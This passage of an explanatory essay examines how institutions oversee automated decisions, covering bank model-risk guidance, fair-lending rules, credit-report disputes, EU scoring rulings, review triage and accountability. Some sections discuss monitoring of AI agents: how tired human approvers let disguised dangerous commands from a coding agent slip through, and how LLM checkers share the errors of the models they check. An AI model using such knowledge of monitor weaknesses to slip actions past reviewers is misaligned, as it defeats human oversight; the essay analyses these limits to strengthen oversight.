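
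Banks also keep a *model inventory*, a list of their models with enough information to understand the risks of each. The inventory is most useful when models share a weakness. If a bank's car loan, credit card and mortgage models all use the same field in a credit report, a fault in that field will affect all three. If the inventory records data sources, the bank can use it to find which models to check. The guidance recommends assessing such shared dependencies as well as each model separately.

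Many banks buy models from vendors that keep the code secret. The agencies still recommend that the bank study the model's design and compare its results with actual outcomes. A bank can use repayment records to find out that a model is failing even if nobody there can read its code. Defendants in New York had no comparable record for checking the medical examiner's secret DNA software.

### What the 2026 guidance left out

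The new guidance is not binding, and the agencies promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks should "generally" validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

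The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. They planned to ask banks and others about these systems, and in the meantime they leave each bank to decide on suitable controls.

The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical theory behind them. That is sensible if the aim is to spare banks from validating every spreadsheet. But an institution that adopted the banks' guidance with this definition would exempt Robodebt's averaging, which was simple arithmetic, and PxDx, which Cigna describes as a program that only matches codes.

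The guidance also deals mainly with risks to the bank. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, which is narrower than SR 11-7's "adverse consequences". If a scorecard wrongly refused Ana, the bank would lose the profit on one loan and might never notice.

### Overrides with a record

A loan officer could still approve Ana, perhaps because she left her last job for a better-paid one. Lenders call this a low-side override. In a high-side override, an officer refuses someone who passed. A careful lender logs both, with the officer's name and reason.

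The bank can later judge its officers' approvals by how many of the borrowers default. The scorecard predicts that about 12% of applicants with 150 points will default. If only 6% of those the officers approve default, the officers are using information that the scorecard leaves out. If 20% default, the bank should let officers override the scorecard less often. Few of the reviewers described so far get such clear feedback on their decisions.

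High-side overrides are harder to grade, because the bank never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. They can also reintroduce prejudice. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals often overrode the AI without removing its discrimination. A bank can at least use its log to check whether officers make exceptions more often for some groups than for others.

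### Comparing approval rates

No reviewer could tell from Ana's file whether the scorecard puts women at a disadvantage. Suppose the bank approves 70% of men and 49% of women. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. Analysts often investigate further when the ratio is below 0.80, a rule-of-thumb threshold from US employment law, although a low ratio doesn't prove discrimination.

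The bank might find that much of the gap comes from the points for time in current job, which penalize people who recently returned from looking after children. If changing those points raised the ratio to 0.90, while defaults among approved applicants rose only from 3.0% to 3.1%, the bank would have a *less discriminatory alternative*. A practical weakness of the test is that analysts often have to estimate applicants' race and sex from names and addresses, because US lenders generally may not ask for either except on mortgage applications.

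For decades, US rules gave lenders a legal reason to run such tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which sets out the details, recognized an "effects test" (also called disparate impact), under which a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it disadvantaged a protected group without adequate justification.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed that test in April 2026. Its new commentary (reproduced in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*) still prohibits neutral criteria that stand in for a protected trait if someone designed or applied them intending to favor or disadvantage people based on that trait. The CFPB argues that the statute's words "on the basis of" don't cover effects alone,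 and that an effects test may push lenders to balance applicants by race.

The change took effect on July 21. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others had already sued over it in Washington, D.C. The plaintiffs include firms that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models, so these firms also have a commercial interest in the case (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may well win there. In November the agency asked the judge to uphold the rule (Perera, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*, 2026). Two other groups filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts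 in late October.

The CFPB has also closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). Lenders may keep testing for disparate impact anyway, because Illinois has enacted its own standard for credit, as Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) notes, and a court may yet restore the federal one.

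However the statute should be read, the amendment weakens a check that individual review can't replace. A scorecard can apply the same rule to every applicant and still refuse far more women than it needs to. Someone has to compare thousands of results to discover this, and federal law now gives lenders less reason to pay for the comparison.

### How a score becomes reasons

Regulation B still requires lenders to explain refusals. The bank must notify Ana of its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refuses her, the notice must give specific reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. When Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, a Senate committee expected it to help applicants correct mistakes and improve their credit.

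Under the regulation, the bank can't just tell Ana that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to identify the factors that lowered her total. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, accepts two ways of doing this. The bank can compare her points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as its reasons for refusing her.

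| Factor | Ana's points | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 15 | 47 | −32 | 50 | −35 |
| Card limits in use | 40 | 42 | −2 | 50 | −10 |
| Oldest account | 45 | 36 | +9 | 38 | +7 |
| Time in job | 20 | 33 | −13 | 28 | −8 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 24 | +6 | 25 | +5 |

Late payments are the first reason under both methods. The second is the applicant's time in her job under one method and her use of credit cards under the other, even though her record and score are the same. The bank could honestly give either answer, but each depends on a comparison that it doesn't have to disclose.

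The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The bank may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to repayment. If Ana had passed the scorecard but an officer had refused her after reading the file, the reasons would have to come from what the officer considered. If the bank relied on a bureau's general credit score, it couldn't satisfy ECOA just by passing on the key factors behind that score.

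The bank doesn't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against Ana, so it may write "length of employment" without adding that hers was too short. She won't learn how many points she lost or what would have changed the outcome.

Even so, she can check the facts. If the notice cites "late payments" but she has paid every bill on time, she knows that something in the file is wrong. But she can't do much about a bad rule. If the scorecard's designers gave job changes too much weight, thousands of applicants might receive the same accurate reason, and each would see only their own notice. The bank holds all the notices and could count how often each reason appears. A sudden rise in one reason may be the earliest sign of a faulty data field.

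Reasons are harder to derive from a machine-learning model with hundreds of interacting inputs, because no input has a fixed number of points. Analysts can estimate each input's contribution by changing or removing it and recalculating the score. But if two inputs carry nearly the same information, different methods can assign them different shares of the effect on the score, so the reason given for a refusal may be specific but unreliable.

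The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) stated that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the regulation still requires lenders to give reasons. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) applied this requirement to a bank that had refused a mortgage because it couldn't determine whether the applicant's income would continue. It advised the bank not to give "insufficient income" as the reason, because the current income was sufficient.

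### When the credit report is wrong

Suppose the late payments belong to another woman with a similar name, and the bureau put her account in Ana's file. The scorecard worked as designed, but without those late payments Ana would have scored 195 points and received the loan.

In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with help. About one in five had an error that at least one bureau corrected after a dispute. For about 5%, the errors were serious enough that they might have paid more for credit. The same rate among the roughly 200 million Americans with credit reports would be about 10 million people.

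Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Ana can dispute the entry for free. The bureau must reinvestigate, usually within 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time. Within five business days, it must send her dispute and all the relevant information to the lender that reported the late payments, which must also investigate. If nobody can verify the entry, the bureau must correct or delete it.

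Bureaus send most disputes to lenders through an electronic system called e-OSCAR. A bureau employee or program reduces Ana's letter to one or two standard codes, such as the one for an account that isn't hers, and may add a line of text and attach her documents. The lender's employee compares this information with the lender's records and replies that the entry is correct, needs a change or should be deleted.

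Comparing the bureau's file with the lender's records works if the bureau copied something wrongly, but if the lender's records contain the mistake, the comparison will only confirm it. In 2012 the CFPB reported that the three national bureaus settled about 15% of disputed items themselves and sent the other 85% to the lenders and others who had supplied the data. The bureaus didn't yet forward people's documents, so the lender often decided without seeing the evidence. In 2013 the bureaus added a way to send attachments.

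Federal appeals courts have required credit bureaus and lenders to do more than compare records when a consumer disputes an entry. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), the court held that a bureau sometimes has to look beyond the lender's reply. Trans Union expected its clerks in that case to complete ten investigations an hour. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), another court held that lenders must also investigate reasonably, after a bank had mostly just matched a customer's details with its own computer file.

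Reviewing disputes properly is expensive at high volume. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, was handling about 765,000 disputes a month when the CFPB fined it $15 million in January 2025. If its reviewers spent 12 minutes on each dispute and worked six hours a day, as in the example agency, Equifax would need about 1,200 of them to review every dispute properly. The CFPB found that Equifax had ignored documents people sent, let deleted errors return to credit reports, and sent confusing letters about the results. Equifax settled without admitting the findings.

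Some disputes don't deserve 12 minutes of review. Bureaus complain that credit repair companies send masses of identical letters disputing accurate debts, hoping that someone will miss the deadline and the entry will be removed. The law lets bureaus reject frivolous disputes, but a hurried clerk may mistake Ana's letter for one.

Codes lose detail that could settle an individual dispute, but they make thousands of disputes easy to compare. If one lender's accounts draw far more "not mine" disputes than other lenders' accounts, a bureau can look for a fault in that lender's data. The public lost one way to look for such patterns in 2026, when, as Ballard Spahr reports, the CFPB stopped publishing people's descriptions of their complaints. Most of the complaints the agency receives are about credit reporting.

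Some scoring errors leave nothing in a person's credit report to dispute. For about three weeks in 2022, a coding error at Equifax changed credit scores that the company sent to lenders. By Equifax's count, fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. An applicant whose score was affected could have checked every entry in her report and found them all correct.

If Ana wins her dispute, the bureau will correct the report, but she will usually have to apply for the loan again.

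### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments

A European applicant may have a claim against the company that produced the score. After a lender turned her down, a woman in Germany asked SCHUFA, the country's leading credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

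The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bureau would claim that it decided nothing and the lender usually couldn't explain a score it had bought.

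A lender can't close off that argument by having an employee review the score before each refusal if she nearly always follows it. The Court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the reliance to count as strong, but a log of how often officers override the score would be useful evidence. If officers approve 30% of applicants with low scores, the score is one consideration among several, but if they approve one in a thousand, it effectively determines the outcome. A bureau that falls under Article 22 needs one of the permitted grounds and generally has to let people contest the result before a human being.

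The Court ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had produced her result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

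For Ana, such an explanation would add a good deal to the American notice. Using less than 30% of her card limits would raise her score only to 165, and having one late payment instead of several would raise it to 175. She would pass with no late payments. She would therefore know to dispute the late payments, and that she would pass if she had them all removed from her record.

The scorer can object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the scorer's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. This review is slow, handles one case at a time, and is available only to people who ask. Refused applicants in the United States receive a notice without a legal fight, and for most of them that may matter more than a better explanation they would never request.

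### The loans that nobody made

If the bank refuses Ana, it will never learn whether she would have repaid. The same is true of everyone else below 180 points, except the few whom officers approved. The bank's outcomes analysis therefore shows how many of its approvals were mistakes, but almost nothing about its refusals.

The gap can let an error persist. Suppose the scorecard underestimates how likely recent immigrants are to repay because their older accounts are abroad. The bank refuses most of them, so it gathers few repayment records from them and builds its next scorecard on data that can't correct the mistake. Its default rate may look excellent throughout because it covers only the loans the bank approved.

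*Reject inference* is the attempt to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest approach assumes that they would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar records, which is what is in doubt. David Hand and William Henley argued in 1993 that no such method can reliably improve a model without further assumptions or new information. A lender can get some information by checking how refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere, but only for those another lender accepted.

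A better source is a small experiment in which the bank lends to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Suppose it accepts 100 applicants with about 150 points, loses $6,000 on each default and earns $300 on each good loan. If 12 default, the test costs about $46,000. The bank would learn how often these applicants default, which it could not learn from any amount of data on its existing customers. But it might reasonably ask whether it is fair to lend to people more likely to fall into debt.

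The example agency has an advantage over the bank because whether a recipient qualifies for a benefit depends mostly on present facts. An auditor can reread a stopped case as easily as a continued one and measure the mistakes in both groups. But each answer takes 12 minutes of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer may be wrong. The bank can see whether borrowers repay without anyone having to judge the file again.

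Content moderation and medical insurance differ more from credit scoring, because someone has to judge whether a post was hateful or a test was necessary, and no later event shows whether that judgment was right. Moderators and insurers can still copy the controls that don't depend on repayment, such as independent validation, an inventory, logged overrides and coded reasons, and they can use carefully audited cases in place of outcomes.

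A bank loses money when it approves a bad loan, so it has its own reason to look for that kind of mistake. An insurer that refuses a valid claim, or a government that collects a debt nobody owes, may gain from the error until someone objects, so it would also need some other reason to look for its mistakes.

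## Choosing which cases people read, and limiting how many arrive

The example agency could use a score to triage its 5,000 daily recommendations, choosing which ones a person reads. This is a more modest use than a bank's, where the score determines which applicants get loans. The agency's score would estimate how likely each recommendation is to be wrong. The riskiest would go to a reviewer, and the rest would take effect unread. The agency could build the score from the software's confidence in each answer, or train a second model on audited cases.

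### Where to set the threshold

If staff time were the only limit, the agency should review a case whenever the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the cost of the review:

chance of error × detection rate × harm from an error > cost of a review

Suppose a 12-minute review costs $10, a wrong decision costs the recipient $1,000, and reviewers detect 60% of errors. A case is then worth reading if its chance of being wrong is above about 1.7%. The average recommendation has a 2% chance of being wrong, so even a randomly chosen case is narrowly worth the $10, leaving aside the harm reviewers do when they stop a correct recommendation. By this rule the agency should hire more reviewers. With only ten, it can read only the 300 cases most likely to be wrong, which leaves out some that are worth reading.

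The threshold should also depend on how serious the possible mistake is. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assigns penalties to the mistakes of an AI agent that writes and runs code. The penalty is 1 for asking a person about a harmless action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. With these penalties, the agent should ask if there is more than a 2% chance that an action should be blocked, or more than about a 17% chance that a less serious action needs approval.

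Suppose the example agency's 300 riskiest recommendations contain half of the day's 100 errors. Reviewers who detect 60% of errors would catch 30 a day, compared with 3.6 from a random 300 and 15 from a hurried look at everything. They might also detect a larger share of errors, since people miss rare targets more often and one in six of these cases would be wrong instead of one in fifty. Even a less accurate risk score would beat the hurried look, as long as the 300 cases it picked contained more than 25 errors.

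### Errors that the score does not recognize

The other 50 errors still take effect every day. Suppose they all come from the field that records a one-off payment as monthly income. If the score relies on the same field, it will rate these cases as safe, and no reviewer will open them. A random sample of 300 cases a day would have included about three of them.

Retraining the score on reviewers' findings won't solve this, because those findings cover only the files they read. The new score would only get better at recognizing faults the agency already knew about. A bank has the same problem with applicants it refuses, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

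The agency therefore needs to reserve part of its review capacity for randomly chosen cases. It could review the 225 riskiest cases and 75 drawn at random from the rest. If errors were spread evenly among the riskiest 300, reviewers would catch about seven fewer a day through triage. But on more than half of days, the random cases would include at least one with the misread payment, and tracing that mistake to its cause and fixing it would prevent 50 errors a day. Reviewers can also use the random cases to estimate how many errors the score misses, which is why Deng's method for authorizing automation includes audits of transactions that the software handled alone.

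### Cases that people judge better

Selecting cases by risk score gives people the ones where the software is most likely to be wrong, but people may not do better on those. Suppose the software has a 30% chance of misjudging a tangled self-employment record, and a reviewer has a 40% chance. On a file with a handwritten doctor's note, the software has a 10% chance of error and the reviewer has a 2% chance. Selection by risk score would give the reviewer the first file, although she would be more useful on the second.

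*Learning to defer* means training a model to hand over the cases that people judge better. For each case, a component called a gate either keeps the software's answer or passes the case to a person, who decides it. Training penalizes the gate whenever the answer it selects is wrong. Developers can train the gate together with the software that makes the decisions, or add it afterward. Both approaches need many examples that include a person's answer as well as the correct one, which an agency can't supply if it has kept only a log of approvals.

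Most of these methods assume that a person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, counts how many cases the person has handled in a session. The simulated reviewer's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up period, then falls, slowly at first and then faster, before levelling off. The gate learns to account for this when deciding whether to hand over a case, while keeping the total number of handovers within a set range.

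Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of the work between the AI and the person. FALCON beat the best older method by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the collection. They also trained each method for particular patterns of fatigue on the everyday objects. FALCON's lead there was about five points when the reviewer tired quickly and less than one point when the reviewer stayed accurate.

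The reviewers in these tests were all simulated. One test used a decline measured in real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON still outperformed the other methods. But the simulated reviewer's accuracy in that test depended only on how many cases it had handled, not on how hard each image was. The experiment therefore leaves out much of the reason for deferring to people, which is that some cases suit them better than others.

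At the example agency, a careful reviewer reads 30 files a day and a hurried one looks at 500. If fatigue builds up with the number of cases, it affects the hurried reviewer much more.

### When asking more often makes things worse

Turan uses a similar simulated reviewer to find out how many of a coding agent's actions should go to a person for approval. The test set has 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, such as disguised commands to delete files. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model then gave each action a risk score. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a certain number of actions. Its accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each further action, until it catches only 20% of the dangerous ones.

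| Actions reviewed before fatigue begins | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If fatigue begins after 25 actions and the reviewer sees all 125, her accuracy reaches its lowest level around the 65th. By then she has used much of her best attention on harmless actions. Sending her fewer actions lets some dangerous ones through without review, but she catches a larger share of those she sees.

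The result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan stresses was assumed and not measured in people. It also requires a score that can at least partly distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. If the score were useless, sending everything to the reviewer would be safest even in this model, because a tired reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five.

The percentages are not targets for a real office. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The labels are also one person's judgment. When Turan had a language model label the actions as three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the three agreed only moderately, and their majority matched the original labels 74% of the time. But the general idea is plausible, and the medical center that cut its drug alerts by 75% acted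 on a similar one.

### Limiting the inflow

An institution can also reduce the number of cases that arrive. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes keeping the work of review within capacity:

number of cases × time per case ≤ reviewing time available

To satisfy the rule, the example agency could admit only 300 cases a day.

Naito's argument for limiting how many cases arrive, instead of just hiring more reviewers, depends on the workload growing. If the workload grows by a fraction *g* each year and capacity is fixed at *s* times today's workload, the workload reaches capacity after ln(*s*)/ln(1+*g*) years. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years. Hiring can keep up only if the staff grows by at least the same percentage each year as the workload.

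Naito is writing about institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, where AI has made submissions easy to produce. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

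Under the proposal, the institution fixes the hours its reviewers work and admits ordinary submissions directly. People must first give up some time if they submit too often, or if their submission is unusually long or complex by simple counts of pages or claims. In Naito's illustration, they wait two hours or more per submission at an office that checks identity documents. A submission that scores eight times the threshold would require 16 hours. The institution never has to judge the quality of the content. Naito uses the waiting room only to show that such a system is possible, and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

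The cap protects the time available for each review, but it doesn't prevent a backlog. If demand keeps growing, the institution must turn away or delay a larger share of cases every year. In Naito's simulation, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. In the median run, half of demand still exceeded capacity by year 10, and more than 90% did by year 20. These results depend on assumed growth rates. The advantage also disappears in most runs if submitters learn to get around the complexity score within about six years.

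Delay and refusal also harm people. If the example agency admitted 300 cases a day and paid nobody else until a reviewer was free, 4,700 people a day would join the queue, nearly all of them with correct recommendations. That would be far worse than letting 100 errors through. Naito replies that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway, by hurrying, and that people can at least challenge an openly stated rule. This reply is good for patents, because the design preserves an applicant's legal filing date, but weak for someone who needs the money to pay this month's rent.

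Somebody also has to choose who waits. A first-come queue favors people who submit in bulk, and fees favor the rich. Waiting in person is hardest for people who are disabled or live far away. Naito acknowledges this and proposes hardship waivers and separate lanes for urgent proceedings. Legal or political opposition can also defeat such limits. The US patent office adopted a limit on the number of claims per application in 2007 and rescinded it in 2009 after a legal challenge. Limits on lawsuits are even harder to justify, because people have a right to go to court.

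Naito leaves out institutions that control their own caseload, but a cap may suit some of them better. If the department behind Robodebt had sent only as many notifications as its officers could investigate, it would have recovered less money, but the limit would not have left anyone without income.

The example agency could apply the same principle by letting recommendations to continue payments take effect, while limiting recommendations to reduce or stop them to the 300 a day that people can review. Everyone else's payments would continue in the meantime. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, and some who should get more would still be underpaid. But the agency would bear most of the cost of its shortage of reviewers, so it would have a reason to hire more.

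### Automated checkers

A second program could check all 5,000 recommendations without getting tired. In Anthropic's study, the classifier's detection rate stayed flat while the testers' fell.

Naito rightly objects that a person who approves a case because the checker passed it has not reviewed anything. Such an approval would be as empty as a robo-signed affidavit. Naito also objects that a fallible checker must itself be checked. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the agency can measure the checker's error rate with a random audit that doesn't need to grow with the number of cases.

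A more serious problem is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the software. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given them itself.

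Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much newer models' errors overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as they would by chance.

That overlap makes a second model much less useful as a checker. If two models were each wrong 8% of the time and their errors were independent, the second would catch 92% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong rises from 8% to 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. The second would then catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes.

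The agency could look for a checker that fails on different cases. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely downloadable (open-weight) models. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time. By the same kind of arithmetic, one of them would catch about 57% of a leading model's mistakes but also flag about a third of its correct answers, which would mean roughly 1,600 false alarms a day at the example agency.

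Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer another way to choose. They compared 38 models' writing by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers. Pairs in the least similar group shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as pairs in the most similar group, but still more than chance would predict.

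Adding checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Under a standard formula, *n* checkers whose errors have an average correlation *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

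People often disagree about Kohli's items too. "Wrong" here means differing from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the overlap could reflect ambiguous sentences, although Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only a small part of it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test closer to an agency's work. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right. An agency might therefore do better to have a person read the case when models disagree than to let the majority decide.

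None of these studies tested models on benefits files. With those files, the checker and the software could also fail together because they rely on the same data. If a one-off payment were recorded as monthly income, even two entirely different models would accept it if they saw only that field. A simpler program that compares the field with the original payslip could catch the mistake.

Suppose the example agency used a checker that caught 40% of the software's mistakes and objected to 3.5% of its correct recommendations, roughly what the correlation between the leading models implies. It would flag 40 errors and about 170 correct cases a day. The ten reviewers could read all of these properly, catch 24 of the 40 errors, and still have time for about 90 cases chosen at random. The random cases would include about one of the 60 errors the checker missed each day.

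## Making an institution answer for the whole system

Reviews, random samples and appeals can produce evidence that the example agency's software is making mistakes, but they don't oblige anyone to act on it. The Board of Veterans' Appeals audited its drafts for nearly 15 years without improving its decisions, and Australia's welfare department kept averaging incomes after a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method.

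*System-level accountability* means that an institution must answer for how it designs, tests, monitors and corrects a decision system, as well as for single outcomes. Adding audits doesn't achieve this, because someone must also have to act on what the auditors find. The arrangement has five parts:

- a named owner with the power to stop the system
- evidence, before launch, that the software and the people checking it do their jobs
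- monitoring with limits fixed in advance, so that a bad result triggers action
- a duty to reopen past cases when someone finds a fault
- an outside body that can check the other four

In 1980, the US Social Security hearings office audited its decisions but had little accountability. According to Mashaw, its quality reviewers waited to examine decisions until it was too late to correct wrong awards, because earlier checks would have delayed payments. They also didn't send mistakes back to the judges who had made them.

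### Mashaw's "management side" of due process

In a 1973 report and a 1974 article, which Marcus and colleagues revisit, Mashaw argued that hearings and appeals protect claimants who know the program and can assemble and present evidence. Most people who claimed welfare or disability benefits could not do that. He therefore wanted agencies to take responsibility for finding their own errors.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took up the idea in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973). It recommended that agencies set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continuously measure their decisions against them, and use the results to improve. Citron later made a similar argument about software, proposing that quality control partly replace the hearings that automation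 makes ineffective.

An agency that checks its own work can find faults that claimants are unlikely to report. A 2021 draft recommendation by ACUS lists inadequate notices among the problems that quality assurance can identify. If a notice leaves a claimant unaware that she can appeal, she probably won't appeal over the notice.

Staff can improve a score without improving decisions. An office with a speed target can meet it by refusing a claim that lacks a document instead of asking for the document. ACUS's recommendation would partly guard against this by having agencies score the decision, the effort to gather evidence and the fairness of the procedure separately. The hurried office would then do well on speed but badly on gathering evidence. Someone with no stake in the scores should do the measuring, since the Board of Veterans' Appeals looked accurate mainly because its own attorneys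 graded leniently.

An agency can also meet a target honestly and still treat people wrongly. Mashaw considered a rule requiring every disability judge to grant 35% of claims each month, give or take five percentage points. The large differences between judges would almost disappear, but claimants would be competing for a limited share of awards, even though the law entitles everyone who meets the definition of disability to benefits.

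### Green's two stages

An agency that waits until after launch to measure errors has already exposed people to them. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in a written report and then get public approval before they use it.

The report would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was, as many campaigners say of police facial recognition. For the rest, Green considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, an institution can largely automate it. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and also in mixed cases unless rigorous tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

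The agency would also need evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests testing people and the software together in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. None of the 41 oversight policies he surveyed required such a test before launch. At the example agency, managers who wanted reviewers to spend 43 seconds on each case would have to show how many errors people catch in that time.

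A laboratory test may make reviewers look better than they are, as it seems to have done with the radiologists Evans and colleagues studied. A realistic test would need rare errors and long sessions, and the agency would still have to keep measuring after launch, as Green recommends.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments, as US agencies do when they make regulations. This stage might have stopped Robodebt, because the department would have had to describe income averaging in public and explain why it was legal.

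Approval can become a formality too, especially if a vendor writes the report and the council lacks the expertise to question it. It also takes time, and meanwhile people keep making whatever mistakes the software would have prevented. The delay is easier to justify for a system that can cut off someone's income than for one that sorts mail.

Green also argues that leaders who adopt an algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it shouldn't be able to blame the staff when oversight fails. He would still hold staff accountable, but judge them by what they could reasonably have done.

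### Management as a constitutional duty

Marcus and colleagues go further than Green and argue that the US Constitution should sometimes require this kind of management. They write about state civil courts, where banks and landlords who have lawyers face people who don't. They would keep the hearing but have judges ask the questions that an unrepresented person doesn't know to raise. Courts would also design, monitor and improve their procedures to reduce errors across all cases.

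They find support in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011). A South Carolina court had jailed a father for twelve months for not paying child support. The judge had asked whether he wanted to say anything, but nobody had told him that the key issue was whether he could afford to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had no right to a lawyer. It still found the procedure inadequate, because the state court had not used safeguards such as a notice explaining this issue, a form asking about his finances, and an express finding that he could pay. A form can help everyone who comes before the court, and someone has to design and maintain it.

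One example of the managerial part is the Los Angeles County Superior Court's review of requests for default judgments. The court receives about 30,000 a year, mostly against people who have not answered a lawsuit over a debt. Staff attorneys use checklists to confirm that the creditor has filed the documents California requires, but they have only a few minutes for each case and make errors. In summer 2026 the court began using an AI tool for the same check. Marcus and colleagues argue that if the tool works as well as early tests suggest, due process should require such checks in states with similar document rules, because the checks would cost almost nothing.

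No lower court has read *Turner* broadly enough to impose duties on courts or judges beyond those the justices prescribed for child support cases. Marcus and colleagues also worry that courts might stop experimenting if every successful experiment could become a constitutional obligation.

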